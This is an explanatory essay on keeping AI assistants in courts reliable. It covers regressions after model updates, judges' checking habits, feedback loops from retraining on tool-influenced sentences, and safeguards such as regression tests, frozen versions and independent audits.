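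In one of their examples, a simple sum, a teacher has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The old model correctly calculated her weekly earnings as $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is what she would earn if she taught only five classes from Monday to Friday in total, plus the eight on Saturday.

A court would like to know which correct answers an update has made wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence was the best signal. On one large test, it identified these errors with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. In live use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the AUC fell to 0.59 to 0.63, not much better than chance.

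They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repaired some spoiled answers but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three examples they discuss in detail had a clear net gain. Several of the signals they tested require access to a model's inner workings, which companies usually don't give to customers who pay to use their models.

These were small models answering general questions without the step-by-step reasoning that newer systems use, so the rates may be quite different for a court assistant. But a better average can hide new errors whatever the exact rate. Sheng and Lu note that changing a model's standing instructions can have the same effect, although they didn't test this. If so, even a one-sentence correction to those instructions would require rerunning all the old cases.

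Replacing the model also makes the earlier correction record harder to use. Repairs to the document collection remain, but the new model has its own unknown faults, for which T starts again at zero. Instructions that maintainers wrote to correct the old model's recurring errors may be useless or harmful with the new one.

### When judges' habits no longer fit the tool

Judges learn from experience which outputs to check. Hatherley describes 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues, which found that software updates can disrupt this knowledge and sharply reduce how well people and software perform together. Performance recovers once people learn how the new version behaves, but cases decided in the meantime may suffer.

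An improved tool could lead to worse rulings if the judge keeps checking only the kind of case where the old version often failed. Suppose the old version makes 2 errors in 100 eviction cases and 20 in 100 pension cases. The judge knows this, so she checks every pension draft and catches all 20 errors, but the 2 eviction errors get through. The new version makes only 12 errors in the same cases, 8 on evictions and 4 on pensions. If she still checks only the pension drafts, 8 errors get through instead of 2.

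Judges may not realize that they need to change their habits after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that just telling people about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. Restoring trust is useful if the tool deserves it, but a notice would help judges more if it listed where the new version does worse instead of only announcing an improvement.

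### Learning from decisions the tool influenced

Retraining on recent rulings seems a natural way to keep a tool current, but those rulings may already reflect the tool's advice.

Consider a sentencing tool that recommends 36 months for a kind of burglary for which judges, left alone, would give 24. Judges who use it end up somewhere in between. If they give the tool a weight of w, the average sentence is

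24 + w × (36 − 24)

At w = 0.5, the average sentence is 30 months. If maintainers retrain the tool on these sentences, it will recommend 30 months, then 27 after another round, gradually returning to what judges would have done without it. At w = 0.9, the average sentence is 34.8 months, and it takes seven rounds to remove half of the tool's excess. If judges also come to see the longer sentences as normal, the tool's recommendation may never return to 24 months.

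The feedback makes the tool look more accurate than it is, and this effect grows as judges defer to it more. When judges give its recommendation a weight of w = 0.9, the recommendation differs from the actual sentences by only 1.2 months, although it differs by 12 months from what judges would have chosen by themselves.

A faulty risk score can also add to the selective labels problem. If it exaggerates the risk of a certain group and judges detain everyone in that group, the new data contain no released members whose behavior could expose the fault.

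A language-model assistant can pick up its own past errors without being retrained. If the judge had missed the wrong notice period and signed the order, the order might have entered the database that the assistant searches. A later search on the same question could then have found a genuine court ruling approving 14 days' notice. Leaving AI-assisted rulings out of the database would prevent this, but courts can't easily identify those rulings if they require disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document.

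The best protection is to have judges make some decisions without the tool, much as Dane County did when it withheld the risk scores in half of its cases. A court that retrained a tool only on cases decided without it would avoid the feedback loop, but it would have less data and would withhold a possibly useful tool from some people.

### What can restore the assumptions

Supporters of the gradual plan can answer much of this by changing how courts run these tools. This is a good answer, but each change repairs a different assumption, and only partly.

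Regression tests, which rerun old cases before each release, support the assumption that repairs add no faults. They work best against frequent faults. A new fault that appears in one case out of 100 will almost certainly show up in a test of 1,000 cases, but one that appears in one case out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of being missed. The maintainers should also reserve some cases for the final test, or they will fit the tool to the cases they keep rerunning.

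Freezing a version of the model prevents updates from introducing new faults and gives judges time to learn where it errs. A court that runs the model on its own computers can do this itself, while one that rents access needs a contract that prevents the vendor from replacing the model without notice. Known faults remain in a frozen model, so a sensible compromise would be to keep the same model for a year, update the statutes it uses every day, and put other repairs into a few tested releases. In the European Union, a substantial modification also requires a new assessment, which gives courts another reason to avoid frequent large changes.

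Independent audits raise r, since they don't depend on a busy judge noticing the error. If outside lawyers examine a random tenth of the drafts, and half of the failures in those drafts lead to a real repair, r rises by about 0.05. This matters little for faults that judges already see. For the ten hidden faults in the earlier example, it raises r from 0.02 to about 0.07 and lowers their limit after 10,000 cases from 18 per 1,000 to about 5. Auditors who read the code and data, as PATTERN's reviewers did, can also remove faults before they cause any failures.

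Narrow scope helps keep the mix of cases stable. An assistant that handles only residential evictions in one state also needs fewer documents and rules, so it has fewer possible sources of error. But a good record on evictions is weak evidence of how well the assistant would handle other kinds of cases, so the court has to resist expanding its use on that basis.

These measures make the theory fairly convincing for a points table, a document collection with dates or a citation check. But nobody can use them to count the faults in a language model, so a court would have to rely on repeated measurement of the model itself instead of the limit.

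Critics can overstate what the theory proves, too, because the doubts of Littlewood and Strigini concern extreme targets, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. When they wrote, civil aviation set that target for airliners but excluded software faults, because no available method could show convincingly that software met it. The two researchers consider modest goals achievable and say engineers can often measure them accurately. A court that wants no more than one bad draft in 100 can test for that in a few weeks if it has people to grade the drafts.

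They also suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody needs extremely reliable software. At the time, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so plants needed separate safeguards as well. A court could likewise limit how reliable it will ever assume an assistant to be, and use the assistant only for orders where a judge or the losing party can still correct an error.
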